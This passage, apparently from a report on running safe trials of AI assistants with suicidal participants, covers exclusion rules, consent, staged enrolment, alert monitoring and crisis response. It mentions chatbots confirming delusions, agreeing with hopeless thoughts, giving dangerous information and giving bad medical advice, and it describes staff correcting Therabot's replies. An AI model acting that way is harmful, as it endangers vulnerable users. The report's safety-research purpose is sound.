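Some of the rules also exclude people whom clinicians could manage safely. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 279 US sailors in which a yes to items 3 to 6 of the C-SSRS led to a phone call from a licensed clinician. Hull and colleagues would have turned these sailors away. High scores on two other questionnaires also led to a call. Clinicians reached the sailor in 38 of 55 cases and never judged the danger to be imminent. In a second trial, with veterans who had depression or suicidal thoughts, clinicians judged the acute risk to be low in 83 of 89 conversations.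 *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* describes a trial with 780 participants in which researchers telephoned 40 people because of their PHQ-9 answers and rated none of them as high-risk.

But a low risk rating is weak evidence that someone is safe. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2023 inquiry finding that 82% of people who died by suicide had been rated as having low or no short-term risk. Clinicians in Brenner and colleagues' trials also never reached about three in ten of the people they tried to call, and those people may have been in more danger than the rest. The same uncertainty is a reason against exclusion rules, however, because screening cannot make a trial safe if it misses most of the people who die.

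A team that excludes suicidal people from a trial still needs a plan for participants who become suicidal later. Jaroszewski and colleagues tested an app with 80 adults who had body dysmorphic disorder, a painful preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. They used a screening interview to exclude anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Over the next three months, 42.5% of participants reported thinking about death or suicide, or wondering whether life was worth living. Nobody reported a suicide plan or attempt.

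Some trials remove participants who are at risk. The protocol in *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws anyone who reports suicidal thoughts at a follow-up between weeks 4 and 24. If the product made some people suicidal, the researchers would stop following them, and the average for the remaining participants would look better.

### What exclusion does to the results

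The following figures are invented. Suppose that 13% of an assistant's users have suicidal thoughts. In a given month, 2% of these users and 0.1% of all other users receive a seriously harmful reply. The true rate is then:

0.13 × 2% + 0.87 × 0.1% = 0.347%, or about 0.35%

A trial that excludes everyone with suicidal thoughts would find that 0.1% of users receive a seriously harmful reply, however many people it enrolled. For a million users, the company would expect 1,000 people to receive such a reply, when the real number would be almost 3,500. About 2,600 of them would have suicidal thoughts.

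Dropping the exclusion rule would not be enough to solve the problem. A trial with 200 ordinary users would include about 26 people with suicidal thoughts, and there is a 59% chance that none of them would receive a harmful reply. If the researchers recruited 200 people with suicidal thoughts, that chance would fall to about 2%. They would then need to weight their results, using the formula above, before quoting a rate for all users.

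The example assumes the assistant does worse with suicidal people. If it did equally well with everyone, excluding suicidal people would not distort the rate. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with active suicidal thoughts reported more harmful behaviour from chatbots. This suggests the difference is real, but only a trial that includes such people can measure it.

### The Nock panel

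The most direct expert guidance on whether to admit suicidal people to a study is *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020). The team used the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously, so that a junior member can disagree with a famous one. They then discuss the combined results and vote again, in case anyone has changed their mind.

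Researchers at Harvard and the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up a list of open questions and invited 29 people, including clinicians, ethicists, lawyers, statisticians and people who had been suicidal. Twenty-four answered the first survey, 27 came to a day-long meeting, and 21 of those 27 answered the revised survey. The organisers counted 70% support as agreement and 80% as strong agreement.

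Nineteen of the 21 panelists voted against excluding anyone solely because their suicide risk was high. The two dissenters thought that people at very high risk might be unable to agree to seek crisis care or to answer the phone surveys. The panel also strongly agreed that researchers should not remove participants because their risk rises during the study.

On a separate question, 85.7% opposed making people accept conditions, such as staying in treatment or agreeing to call a hotline when at high risk. They thought the conditions would be hard to enforce, would not make participants safer, and seemed meant to protect the institution. The three who disagreed all wanted participants to agree to seek help when at high risk, to see a clinician when in imminent danger, and to provide data reasonably often.

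The vote reflects the opinions of people who had agreed to spend a day on the subject, many of whom study suicidal people professionally. These researchers know the practical risks well, but they also benefit from permissive rules. More importantly, the panel considered monitoring by phones and wearable devices, not chatbots. A monitoring app collects answers and does not compose replies, so the vote cannot show that suicidal people should be given an AI assistant.

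The objection to conditions applies to AI trials, since a promise to call a hotline is just as hard to enforce there. The dissenters' concern also applies and is more serious. Someone who cannot agree to seek crisis care might turn only to the assistant. Researchers can deal with this by postponing enrolment. If a volunteer needs emergency help on the day of the interview, the team should get them that help and invite them again after the emergency.

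### Trials that enrolled suicidal people

Researchers have already run app trials with people at high risk. In *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation*, Torok, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 455 young Australians with recent suicidal ideation to use a therapeutic app or a comparison app for six weeks.

For *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, Bryan, Simon and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 patients in psychiatric hospitals who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent. Half received OTX-202, an app that uses a chatbot and videos to teach 12 lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy. The others received an app that looked similar but left out the main skills training. All the patients also received usual care and gave the team at least two emergency contacts.

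Among patients the team could follow up, 20 of 127 in the OTX-202 group attempted suicide, compared with 11 of 139 in the other group. The attempt rate at any given time was about twice as high with OTX-202 (hazard ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 4.19), but the true effect could be anything from almost no difference to a fourfold increase. A broader count that included interrupted and aborted attempts was lower in the OTX-202 group, with 34 attempts compared with 49. The trial therefore does not show that OTX-202 was harmful or that it had the expected benefit, and enrolment stopped early.

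The trial is also good evidence against excluding people with a history of suicide attempts. By the broader count, people who had attempted suicide before made 78 of the 83 attempts. If the researchers had excluded these people, they would have seen only five attempts and learned almost nothing about the outcome that mattered most.

Bryan's *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth* reports on a smaller study of 59 outpatients aged 18 to 25. All had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with intent in the past week. Three attempted suicide during the 12 weeks and nobody died. Investigators rated none of the attempts as possibly related to the app, but the study had no comparison group, so this rating rests on their judgement.

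The FDA required these outpatients to be in mental health treatment throughout, which is one of the conditions the Nock panel opposed. This ensured that each participant had a clinician who could help, but it made the results harder to interpret because nobody could separate the app's effect from the treatment's. In a trial of an AI assistant, the same requirement would exclude people who have no other care and may rely on the assistant most. It is a reasonable precaution for the first suicidal participants, but researchers should drop it once they can provide clinical contact themselves.

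These trials show that researchers can recruit suicidal people and follow up with them. They provide less evidence about the safety of general assistants, because the developers of OTX-202 chose its lessons in advance.

### What participants need to know

The Nock panel voted on ten things to tell participants before they consent. The last column of this table adapts each one to an AI assistant. The panel did not vote on these proposed adaptations.

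| What to explain | Panel support | In a trial of an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers can lead staff to intervene or break confidentiality | 100% | Which kinds of messages lead to a call, and from whom |
| That the study will not keep participants safe or alive | 100% | That this holds even if the assistant promises to look after them |
| Who can see the data, including outside developers | 100% | Whether the AI company can read, keep or train on the conversations |
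| How often researchers check answers | 95.2% | The days and hours when a person reads flagged messages |
| When researchers can end someone's participation | 95.2% | Whether they can switch off the assistant but continue the follow-up |
| Whom to contact in a crisis | 95.2% | A number that participants can find without opening the assistant |
| That technology can fail | 95.2% | That the software may miss a message about suicide |
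| That an alarming answer does not lead automatically to hospital | 90.5% | What the clinician will ask on the phone |
| What staff will share if they break confidentiality | 90.0% | Whether relatives or emergency services would see the conversation |
| What monitoring and interventions will take place | 76.2% | Whether people, software or both read the messages |

The list does not cover the risk of the assistant's replies because the panel had in mind apps that only collected data. An AI trial has to explain this risk first, so its consent form should state that the assistant writes new replies that nobody approves beforehand, and that it may agree with hopeless thoughts or give dangerous information. The form should also explain that the researchers are running the trial because they do not know how often this happens. Participants need to know who is paying for the trial. They also need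 to know when their access will end, since some may come to depend on the assistant.

The panel's lowest vote reflects a disagreement among the experts. Some feared that participants who knew exactly how the monitoring worked could evade it, for example by avoiding certain words, but others did not share this concern. In an AI trial, the case for openness about monitoring is stronger because what people confide depends on who they think is reading. The team can describe the kinds of messages that lead to a call without revealing the detector's exact settings.

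The consent form should state exactly when messages are monitored. "We check your messages regularly" could mean every ten minutes or every Friday. It would be better to write, "A clinician reads flagged messages from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day. Nobody reads them at night." The form should include this because some people will decide not to join after reading it.

The consent process should also explain the limits on confidentiality. Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues reproduce sample wording that lists whom researchers may contact if a young participant reports being suicidal, including a therapist, child protection services and the police. Adults should get an equally specific list. Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues also warn that participants may mistake a researcher for a clinician, because both ask sympathetic questions, and feel dismayed when the researcher reports what they disclosed. An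 assistant that talks like a therapist makes this confusion more likely. Before their first conversation, participants should know that the assistant is not their clinician and that what they write to it may reach a person with a duty to act.

### Checking that they understand

Many people sign consent forms without reading them closely. Hull and colleagues' participants consented by opting in while setting up the app, which is convenient but cannot reveal a misunderstanding. In the OTX-202 study with outpatients, researchers obtained consent in person or by video call. A trial that enrols suicidal people should do the same, even if everything else happens online.

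The researcher can then ask participants to explain the important points in their own words. A useful question is, "If you told the assistant at three in the morning that you were about to kill yourself, what would happen?" If a participant says that somebody from the study would come, the researcher should explain the hours again and repeat the question. Someone who still expects a rescue should not start using the assistant that day. Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff practise by role-play to learn to notice confusion that is obvious to a participant but not to a researcher.

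### Capacity that comes and goes

Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, which means they can understand the study, see how it applies to them, weigh the alternatives and state a choice. Most suicidal people can do this, but they can lose the ability for hours or days during an acute crisis. A person in mania may feel too confident to believe that any of the risks apply to them. A person in psychosis may understand every sentence on the consent form and still believe that the assistant has chosen them for a mission.

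Researchers can exclude people by diagnosis or by their current state. Hull and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder, including people whose symptoms were under control. Bryan and colleagues excluded inpatients who could not consent at the time because of, for example, uncontrolled psychosis, mania or intoxication. As a result, their 339 participants included 65 people with bipolar disorder. The outpatient study excluded only untreated or unmanaged psychosis and enrolled one person with a psychotic disorder.

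A person's current state is a better test of whether they can consent than their diagnosis, which does not show whether they can decide today. Assessing that state takes more work, and the assessor should be a clinician who does not benefit from enrolling more people. If it is unclear whether the person can consent, the team can wait a few days and ask again. The team should also tell anyone still in hospital that refusing will not affect their care or delay their discharge.

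A person with well-controlled psychosis may be fully able to decide whether to join a trial and still be in danger from a chatbot that confirms delusions. Researchers may therefore have to delay enrolling them, but should give the risk as the reason and not imply that the person cannot think for themselves.

Participants can also lose capacity after they join, so the team should ask them, while they are well, what they would want if that happened. For example, one participant may want the team to switch off the assistant and call their sister, while another may want a call from their own therapist first. Several of Nock's experts suggested asking participants how they would like the team to respond at different levels of risk. Others thought this unworkable in larger studies, but a trial that already interviews 200 people at enrolment can add this question to the interview.

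### Renewing consent and leaving the trial

Consent signed on the first day is weak permission for a month of conversations, because nobody can predict what they will contain. The outpatients in the OTX-202 study met a researcher every week by video. In an AI trial, such a meeting would be a good time to ask whether the participant still wants to use the assistant and whether anything it wrote has worried them. The team should repeat the full consent conversation after a suicidal crisis, after a major change to the assistant, or when the team learns of a new risk.

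The Nock panel opposed removing participants whose risk rises. This makes sense for a phone survey, which is unlikely to be what endangers them, but an assistant might be. Researchers should therefore be able to stop someone's access to the assistant while continuing to call them and record how they are. Participants should also be able to stop using the assistant and still receive these calls. If they can only stay or quit, researchers will lose track of those who quit because they found the assistant harmful.

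### Payment

The OTX-202 outpatients received $1 for each phone survey and $20 for each weekly assessment, or about $300 over 12 weeks if they completed everything. That is modest for the time involved. Most of the money depended on attending the weekly assessments, where a researcher also asked about suicide risk.

An AI trial can copy this arrangement, but it should pay participants for assessments and never for messages or minutes with the assistant, because people who need the money would then keep talking to it when they would rather stop. Payments should continue if a participant stops using the assistant but still takes part in assessments. The team should also tell participants that disclosing suicidal thoughts will not reduce their pay.

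### Adolescents and their parents

Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues distinguish active parental permission, where a parent signs a form, from passive permission, where researchers assume a parent agrees unless they object. Passive permission brings in more young people and a more representative sample, but review boards usually require or encourage active permission. Boards should insist on it for a trial of an AI assistant, because a parent who never read the letter has not agreed to let their suicidal child test a chatbot.

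Active permission has a serious drawback because a form about suicidal teenagers may reveal to parents that their own child is suicidal. Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, so a trial that needs a parent's signature will mostly recruit teenagers whose parents already know. In some families, the disclosure could be dangerous. Researchers can reduce the problem by talking to the young person alone first and letting them decide whether anyone contacts the parents.

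Parents and children also need to know what the parents will be told later. Under the sample wording in Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues' paper, parents, teachers and schools will not see a young person's answers, except when there is a danger of suicide, harm to others or abuse. Self-injury without any wish to die is harder to classify because it is often not life-threatening, but it raises the risk of suicide and can accidentally cause a severe injury. Lloyd-Richardson and colleagues found no clear guidelines for judging how serious such injuries are. The trial team therefore has to write its own rule, such as telling parents about an injury that needs medical attention, and explain it to parent and child together.

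Other evidence on minors is of limited use. Nock and colleagues acknowledge that their panel did not discuss children and adolescents enough. Hudson and colleagues found that 49 of 89 depression trials with people aged 18 or under excluded some potential participants for risk of suicide or self-harm, and 26 of the 49 did not report how many they excluded. One trial that reported the number turned away more than a third of those it screened. Since minors need more protection and researchers know less about them, trials should begin with adults.

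### A staged order of enrolment

Researchers can open a trial to suicidal people gradually, starting with people at lower risk and moving to those at higher risk once the trial has met conditions set in advance. The following order is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Each stage should favour people who already use AI assistants, because the trial adds less to their exposure.

| Stage | Who joins | What the team must show first |
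|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adults without recent suicidal thoughts | Developers have fixed every dangerous reply found in simulations and red-teaming, and test alerts reach a clinician on time |
| 2 | Adults who wish to be dead but have no thoughts of killing themselves | In stage 1, staff answered every alert and participants could explain who reads their messages |
| 3 | Adults with thoughts of suicide but no intent, all in treatment | In stage 2, staff reached people who stopped responding, and reviewers found no serious harm that the assistant may have caused |
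| 4 | Adults with recent intent or a recent attempt, all in treatment | An independent reviewer found no such harm after 20 and again after 40 people in stage 3 |
| 5 | Adults at the same risk who are not in treatment | Stage 4 passed the same reviews, and the team can provide clinical contact itself |

People who know the condition can contribute before stage 1. In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026), people in recovery helped look for risks in an AI coach for substance use and HIV prevention. They found faults that the developers needed to deal with before any clinical trial, including misinformation about the skills the coach was supposed to teach. The reviews after 20 and 40 people follow the FDA's requirement for the OTX-202 study with outpatients.

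Stage 1 tests the alerts, the consent interview and the staff while mistakes are less likely to be fatal. It cannot show that the assistant is safe for suicidal people. Every stage should have the next stage's safeguards ready, because participants will not stay in the category they joined in, as Jaroszewski and colleagues' trial showed.

The later stages can rule out only large dangers. If none of 20 participants suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. That result justifies enrolling the next 20 under close supervision, but not calling the assistant safe. If new simulations show that an update has substantially changed the assistant's replies, the team should go back a stage.

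Adolescents and people with a history of psychosis or mania need their own sequences of trial stages. Stage 4 results from participants aged 18 to 25 would be the closest available evidence for adolescents. Before enrolling people with a history of psychosis, researchers should show that the assistant does not confirm delusions in long conversations. They should then begin with people whose symptoms are under control and whose clinicians know about the trial.

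Moving slowly also carries risks, since suicidal people outside the trial are meanwhile using the same assistants. Each stage should therefore last weeks rather than years, and the team should publish any serious fault as soon as it finds one.

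## Watching a trial and responding when someone is in danger

At every stage of enrolment, staff have to notice a dangerous message and reach the person who wrote it. The most detailed public account of how this works comes from the trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot that people can talk or write to. Glasner and colleagues ran the trial in two phases, with 624 US adults in April 2026 and 650 others in July, all recruited through websites for research volunteers. For the second phase, they chose people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety so that enough of them would disclose suicidal thoughts. The evaluation was not independent, because the authors' affiliations include a company, Digital Therapeutics, Inc.

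### One alert, step by step

Participants filled in the PHQ-9 on their phones at the start and again after 30 days. The app told them beforehand that a member of the care team might call. Any answer to item 9 other than "not at all" set off an alert. The participant immediately saw a message saying that someone would be in touch, along with the 988 crisis line, and the clinical team got a notice on Slack at the same time. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji and called the participant. The system then kept reminding the clinician until they had recorded what happened.

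In July the team also began using a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) to check each chat for danger after it ended. The model raised an alert if it found suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. The team used the model only to decide whether a clinician should get in touch, and the clinician judged how serious the danger was.

On the phone, the clinician used the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If someone answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth, about whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. That person also received a fuller assessment and, if necessary, a safety plan, which sets out what to do and whom to call when the thoughts return.

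A yes to the fifth question meant acute danger. The clinician would then try to keep the person on the line while a colleague called the emergency contact given at enrolment. If necessary, the clinician could arrange transport to a hospital or request a welfare check, in which police or crisis workers visit the person.

In both phases, clinicians first tried to reach the participant an average of about 11 minutes after the alert. This is fast, but it doesn't include the time before the alert. Someone who disclosed a plan at the start of a two-hour conversation would have waited two hours before anyone was notified. In July, the team could calculate the delay for only 91 of 284 alerts. Clinicians were on duty day and night from Monday to Friday but not at weekends, when 11 alerts arrived. The longest recorded delay was 58 minutes, so most of the weekend alerts are probably among those with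 no recorded delay.

Eight of the 11 weekend alerts came from chats. Glasner and colleagues avoided sending questionnaires when nobody was on duty, but a team cannot choose when a participant will confide in the assistant.

### When nobody answers

In April, 81 of the 624 participants (13%) set off an alert, and clinicians reached 25 of them. In July, 172 of 650 did so, and clinicians reached 73. The July team could also send text messages, and 28 of its 98 successful contacts were by text. Of the 56 people who did not answer the phone in April and were emailed instead, only two acknowledged the email.

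Across both phases, clinicians completed the ASQ with 75 of the 253 people who had set off alerts, and one of them was in acute danger. If the other 178 were similar, two or three of them would also have been in acute danger. The real number may be higher, because the one person found to be in acute danger had not responded to calls, emails or texts after first setting off an alert at the start of the trial. A month later they set off another alert and again did not answer the phone, but they replied to a text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans.

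Many of the people whom clinicians never reached by phone kept talking to Sona, including 48 of 56 in April and 55 of 99 in July. They had 990 more conversations with a chatbot, although no clinician had assessed them. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that continued use does not show that someone is safe, and they suggest trying prompts within the chat. A clinician could also write to the person there, under the clinician's own name, since the person is already replying there.

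Other trials have reached more of the people they called.

| Trial | Cases staff tried to reach | Reached | Danger found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sona, April (Glasner and colleagues) | 81 people | 31% | None acute |
| Sona, July (Glasner and colleagues) | 172 people | 42% | 1 acute |
| Sailors (Brenner and colleagues) | 55 alerts | 69% | 18 at increased acute risk, none imminent |
| Veterans (Brenner and colleagues) | 125 alerts | 71% | 1 high risk, 5 intermediate |
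| App for body dysmorphic disorder (Jaroszewski and colleagues) | 12 alerts | 92% | All low risk |
| IBD-BOOST (*Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol*) | 41 people | 100% | 16 medium risk, none high (one person declined the assessment) |

The trials used different thresholds and risk categories, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Sona's figures may be low because participants had signed up online for a wellness app, and some were surprised that a person called at all. Participants in the trial for body dysmorphic disorder, by contrast, had already spoken to a clinician and had a coach. Repeated attempts also help. In Brenner and colleagues' trial with sailors, more than half of the successful contacts took a second or third attempt. An AI trial could make a test call at enrolment and ask participants to save the team's number, so that they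 recognise a later call.

The team must also decide in advance what to do if someone never answers. Jaroszewski and colleagues could not reach one person who was still using the app. They monitored that person's activity, then withdrew them from the study and emailed referrals. Withdrawal is understandable in a treatment trial, but it ends the researchers' contact with someone who may be getting worse. Nock and colleagues' panel strongly favoured agreeing a personal plan with each participant for this situation. For example, a participant might want the team to text them first, then call their sister and tell her only that it is trying to reach them.

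### False alarms and missed cases

Whether an alert counts as false depends on what it is meant to detect. In July, 30 of the 71 completed ASQ assessments were negative. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that item 9 triggered many alerts because it also covers passive suicidal thoughts. They suggest using the ASQ as the first questionnaire and calling at once only when the danger is acute. Nobody has yet tested the ASQ as a questionnaire people complete alone inside a chatbot.

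In Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a clinician read the flagged conversation before deciding whether to call. Software watched 125 people's chats with a Spring Health prototype and flagged ten of them. Clinicians read each conversation within two hours and called nobody. Five of the flags were for self-harm, but those people had written about subjects such as the death of a relative, a panic attack or feeling like a burden. The study had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so it says little about how many flags would be real among people at risk. (Feeling like a burden is also a warning sign, even when the person does not mention suicide.)

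Brenner and colleagues reduced repeat calls in their trial with veterans. If a clinician had spoken to someone and judged the risk low, that person's usual score became their baseline, and a later alert led to a call only if something had changed. Clinicians decided that 75 of the 200 alerts did not need a call. This approach is sensible for people who have had passive suicidal thoughts for years, though someone could make a new plan without their score changing.

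Missed cases are harder to count. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It caught all 58 that involved active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 that showed no sign of danger. These are good results, but the 309 did not include ambiguous conversations, which are the most difficult to classify. Real cases would also be much rarer in ordinary use. If 20 of 10,000 conversations a day involved active suicidal thoughts, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 65 false alarms, more than three for every real case.

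Clinicians also read the chats of participants who had set off an alert or given a positive answer to item 9, and found no suicidal thoughts that the detector had missed. They did not read other participants' chats, so both the detector and the clinicians could have missed someone who denied suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and only hinted at them to Sona. Glasner and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many disclosures the detector missed.

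A monthly questionnaire would not fill the gap. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, a study of adolescents, compares suicidal thoughts that participants reported as they happened with what they reported later. It found that later questionnaires are especially likely to miss infrequent or mild thoughts. A trial should therefore combine short, frequent questions with monitoring of the chats.

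### How many clinicians a trial needs

Sona's July participants produced 284 alerts in 30 days. At the same rate, 10,000 users would produce about 146 a day:

284 / 650 / 30 × 10,000 ≈ 146

If each alert takes half an hour (a guess that includes repeated calls and notes), responding to them all would take 73 hours a day, or about 13 full-time clinicians before allowing for holidays and sick leave. But the July group had more symptoms than ordinary users would, and 234 of its alerts came from questionnaires. The chats alone would produce about 26 alerts a day.

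In a small trial, staffing needs depend more on the hours of cover than on the number of alerts. With 200 participants like those in July, a team would get about three alerts a day, or 90 minutes of work. But keeping one clinician on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Small trials could share an on-call service if its clinicians know each study's rules and can see enough of the conversation to understand the alert.

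Daily averages also don't show the rush at the start of a trial. In July, 133 people screened positive on the first questionnaire, so if 10,000 similar people joined on one day, the team would have about 2,000 calls to make. In Brenner and colleagues' trial with veterans, alerts fell from 45 in the first week to nine or fewer in each of weeks six to fourteen. Enrolling a few people at a time lets a small team keep up.

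This kind of service becomes unrealistic at the scale of a general assistant. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them a single half-hour call would require about 15,000 full-time clinicians, even if detection were perfect. A company could employ fewer by calling only those in the most immediate danger, but users would then get a different service from the one in a closely staffed trial.

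### How quickly to respond, and with what

Nock's panel of experts voted on how long a team could acceptably wait to respond after learning that a participant is at imminent risk. Of the panel, 94.4% thought the team should respond within 24 hours, 72.2% within 12 hours, and only 22.2% within six. A 12-hour limit lets a team without night staff respond the next morning.

That may be acceptable for a phone survey, but it is too slow for an AI assistant, which may go on making things worse during those 12 hours. If nobody is on duty at night, the researchers should at least make sure the software can stop an unsafe conversation and offer a direct connection to a crisis line. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot, Clare R, that blocks further use and directs people to crisis services when it detects a safety concern. Researchers should also test this feature, because a sudden block can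 feel like a punishment for being honest, and it could leave someone more alone if the assistant is their only company that night.

For low or moderate risk, most experts on the panel thought it was enough to send an automatic message suggesting a crisis line, a clinician or a supportive person. For high risk, 94.4% wanted a team member to contact the participant directly and assess the danger. The experts did not agree on how to define the levels, but they strongly agreed that a team should ask about the participant's desire and intent to die, any plan, and access to the planned method.

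Automatic messages are easy to send, but there is little evidence that they work. MindSite News reports that showing a crisis number has become the standard safe response, although few data support it. In the only study of uptake it mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a phone survey study, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) sent participants a reminder of crisis resources whenever they reported suicidal thoughts. Of the 94 people who answered questions afterwards, only four had decided on their own to use such resources during the month. The others may not have needed them, but an AI trial should not count showing a crisis number as evidence that someone got help.

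### Reading every message

The trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, used closer supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's designers, personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies, according to MedPath's *first clinical trial shows ai therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. CrisisTalk describes three responses to a dangerous message. Therabot offered crisis support and kept the conversation going. A flashing button connected the user to 988, a text line or emergency services, and a member of the care team called or texted to assess the danger. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also describes the button.

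*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults, about half of whom got Therabot straight away. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for example when Therabot had given medical advice. Suicidal ideation came up even though the trial had tried to exclude people who had it, which is another reason for every trial to plan for it.

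Reading every message lets staff catch the assistant's mistakes as well as signs that a user is in danger. Sona's detector looked for suicidal thoughts and threats of harm, so it was not designed to flag bad medical advice given to someone in no danger. But reading everything is only practical in a small trial. Participants in the trial by Heinz and colleagues sent an average of 260 messages each. At that rate, 10,000 users would send 2.6 million messages, not counting the assistant's replies.

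Having staff read every conversation is also much more intrusive, because they see many private details that they do not need in order to keep anyone safe. A reasonable compromise is for software to screen every conversation and for clinicians to read the flagged ones, plus a small random sample to look for missed cases. The team should keep names and quotations out of alerts, because other people may see a notice on a clinician's phone.

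In *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* (Southwick, Gonzales and colleagues, 2025), the university's employee assistance programme called participants who reported suicidal thoughts. Its staff may know the local services well, but a nurse might not want to discuss suicide with a programme connected to her employer. Researchers should let participants choose who calls them wherever they can.

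### Sending the police

The two phases of the Sona trial produced 365 alerts and one welfare check, which was requested for the participant who had disclosed concrete plans by text. That person had declined a full assessment and a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach their emergency contact. The clinician called the county crisis service, which sent local police. The participant told the officers that they did not intend to die, received information about local services and was not taken to hospital.

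We cannot tell from this outcome whether the visit was necessary. The participant may never have intended to act, may have felt better by the time the police came, or may have denied any intent so that they would leave. The decision was still reasonable because the clinician knew of current suicidal thoughts and a plan, and had tried less forceful options first. An unanswered call alone would have been much weaker grounds. If the team had requested a check on everyone it failed to reach, police would have visited 155 people, including some who had reported only a passing suicidal thought and then missed a call at work.

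Nock's panel split evenly on whether to call 911 for a welfare check when someone is at high risk. Some experts thought it should be a last resort, partly because of the danger of police violence against minorities. Others may have thought that a team with evidence of a suicide plan cannot simply stop when the person does not answer. A team can satisfy both positions by requesting visits only when it knows of a specific, immediate danger and cannot confirm the person's safety another way. Where a crisis team without police is available, staff should call it first. Before the trial, they should find out which services cover each participant's address.

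Knorr and Ammerman's team limited police involvement further. At the start of each call, a researcher asked where the participant was and promised to delete the address afterwards. The researcher would request emergency help only if the call revealed acute danger and the participant either refused to seek care or lost contact with the team. If a participant never answered, the team took no further action. No one needed a police visit or hospital admission during the study. The surveys asked about suicidal thoughts but not intent or plans, so the team had little evidence of imminent danger unless a participant spoke to a researcher. People may tell an AI assistant much more, and a team that has read such a detailed disclosure cannot justify doing nothing when the person doesn't answer the phone.

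### People who hide their thoughts

Even so, the prospect of a call strongly affected what people reported in that study. Knorr and Ammerman sent participants three surveys a day for 30 days and called anyone who reported active suicidal thoughts of at least moderate intensity. Afterwards, 81 people remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, and 48 of them (59%) had understated or hidden those thoughts at least once. Among the 49 who had considered hiding them completely, 80% did not want a call, 55% feared a visit from emergency services, and 33% feared involuntary hospitalisation. The researchers had explained their rules in detail, including that a survey answer alone would not lead to such a visit.

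The low threshold for calls may have made concealment more common. Knorr and Ammerman cite an earlier study that called people about high suicidal intent, in which 22% understated it. The studies asked about different things, so the threshold may not explain the gap. But people who learn that admitting to familiar thoughts leads to another phone assessment have a good reason to give a lower rating next time. Of the 17 people who had completed two or more calls, 11 had understated their thoughts.

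Some people want the team to call. Three of the 43 participants who made suggestions said it was easier to be honest knowing the team would check on them. The seven people interviewed for the Sona trial mostly appreciated the contact, and one said it made the app feel "even more real to me". But several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning, and one was uncomfortable giving an unexpected caller an emergency contact's number. Clinicians had reached all seven, so the interviews leave out people who avoided the phone.

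Researchers could try to encourage honest answers by promising not to respond to them. In Spangenberg and colleagues' study of people leaving psychiatric hospital, participants knew that nobody would monitor their answers, and they had a crisis card and emergency numbers in the app. This removed one reason to hide suicidal thoughts, but it meant that nobody saw the warnings from the participant who attempted suicide twice. Spangenberg and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring and reaching out might prevent an attempt, but warn that people who have decided to die may stop answering if they know someone will intervene.

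This design is defensible for a survey when participants understand it and already have other care. It is much harder to defend for a trial that gives suicidal people an AI assistant, because the researchers would be introducing a possible source of danger and choosing not to check whether it causes harm. It is better to check and make the response less frightening. A team can offer a text instead of a call, begin with an automatic message when the risk is low, and reserve calls for signs of intent or a plan. It should explain these rules again halfway through the trial. Some participants will still hide their thoughts, including from the assistant once they know that staff may read the chat.

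### How rescue changes the results

When staff step in, they change what the trial measures. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users would attempt suicide if they used an assistant with no supervision. In a trial, the number would be:

attempts in the trial = attempts without supervision × (1 − d × r × p)

Here d is the share of these people whom staff detect in time, r is the share of those detected whom staff reach, and p is the share of those reached for whom the contact prevents an attempt. If d is 90% and p is 50%, there would be about 8.1 attempts per 1,000 users in a trial where staff reach 42% of the people they detect, and about 5.6 in a trial where they reach 98%. The assistant would look considerably safer in the second trial, even though it is identical in both.

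Researchers cannot reverse the calculation to find the unsupervised rate, because nobody knows p. Knorr and Ammerman tried to measure the effect of a call. When participants had reported stronger suicidal thoughts than usual, their next score, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 0.27 points lower if they had completed a call than if they had not. Many participants thought the calls had helped more than this, but participants' positive mood was sometimes lower after a call than at comparable times without one. The team had not assigned calls at random, and the surveys were too far apart to detect a benefit lasting only minutes. A call could therefore still save someone at a critical moment without changing the average much.

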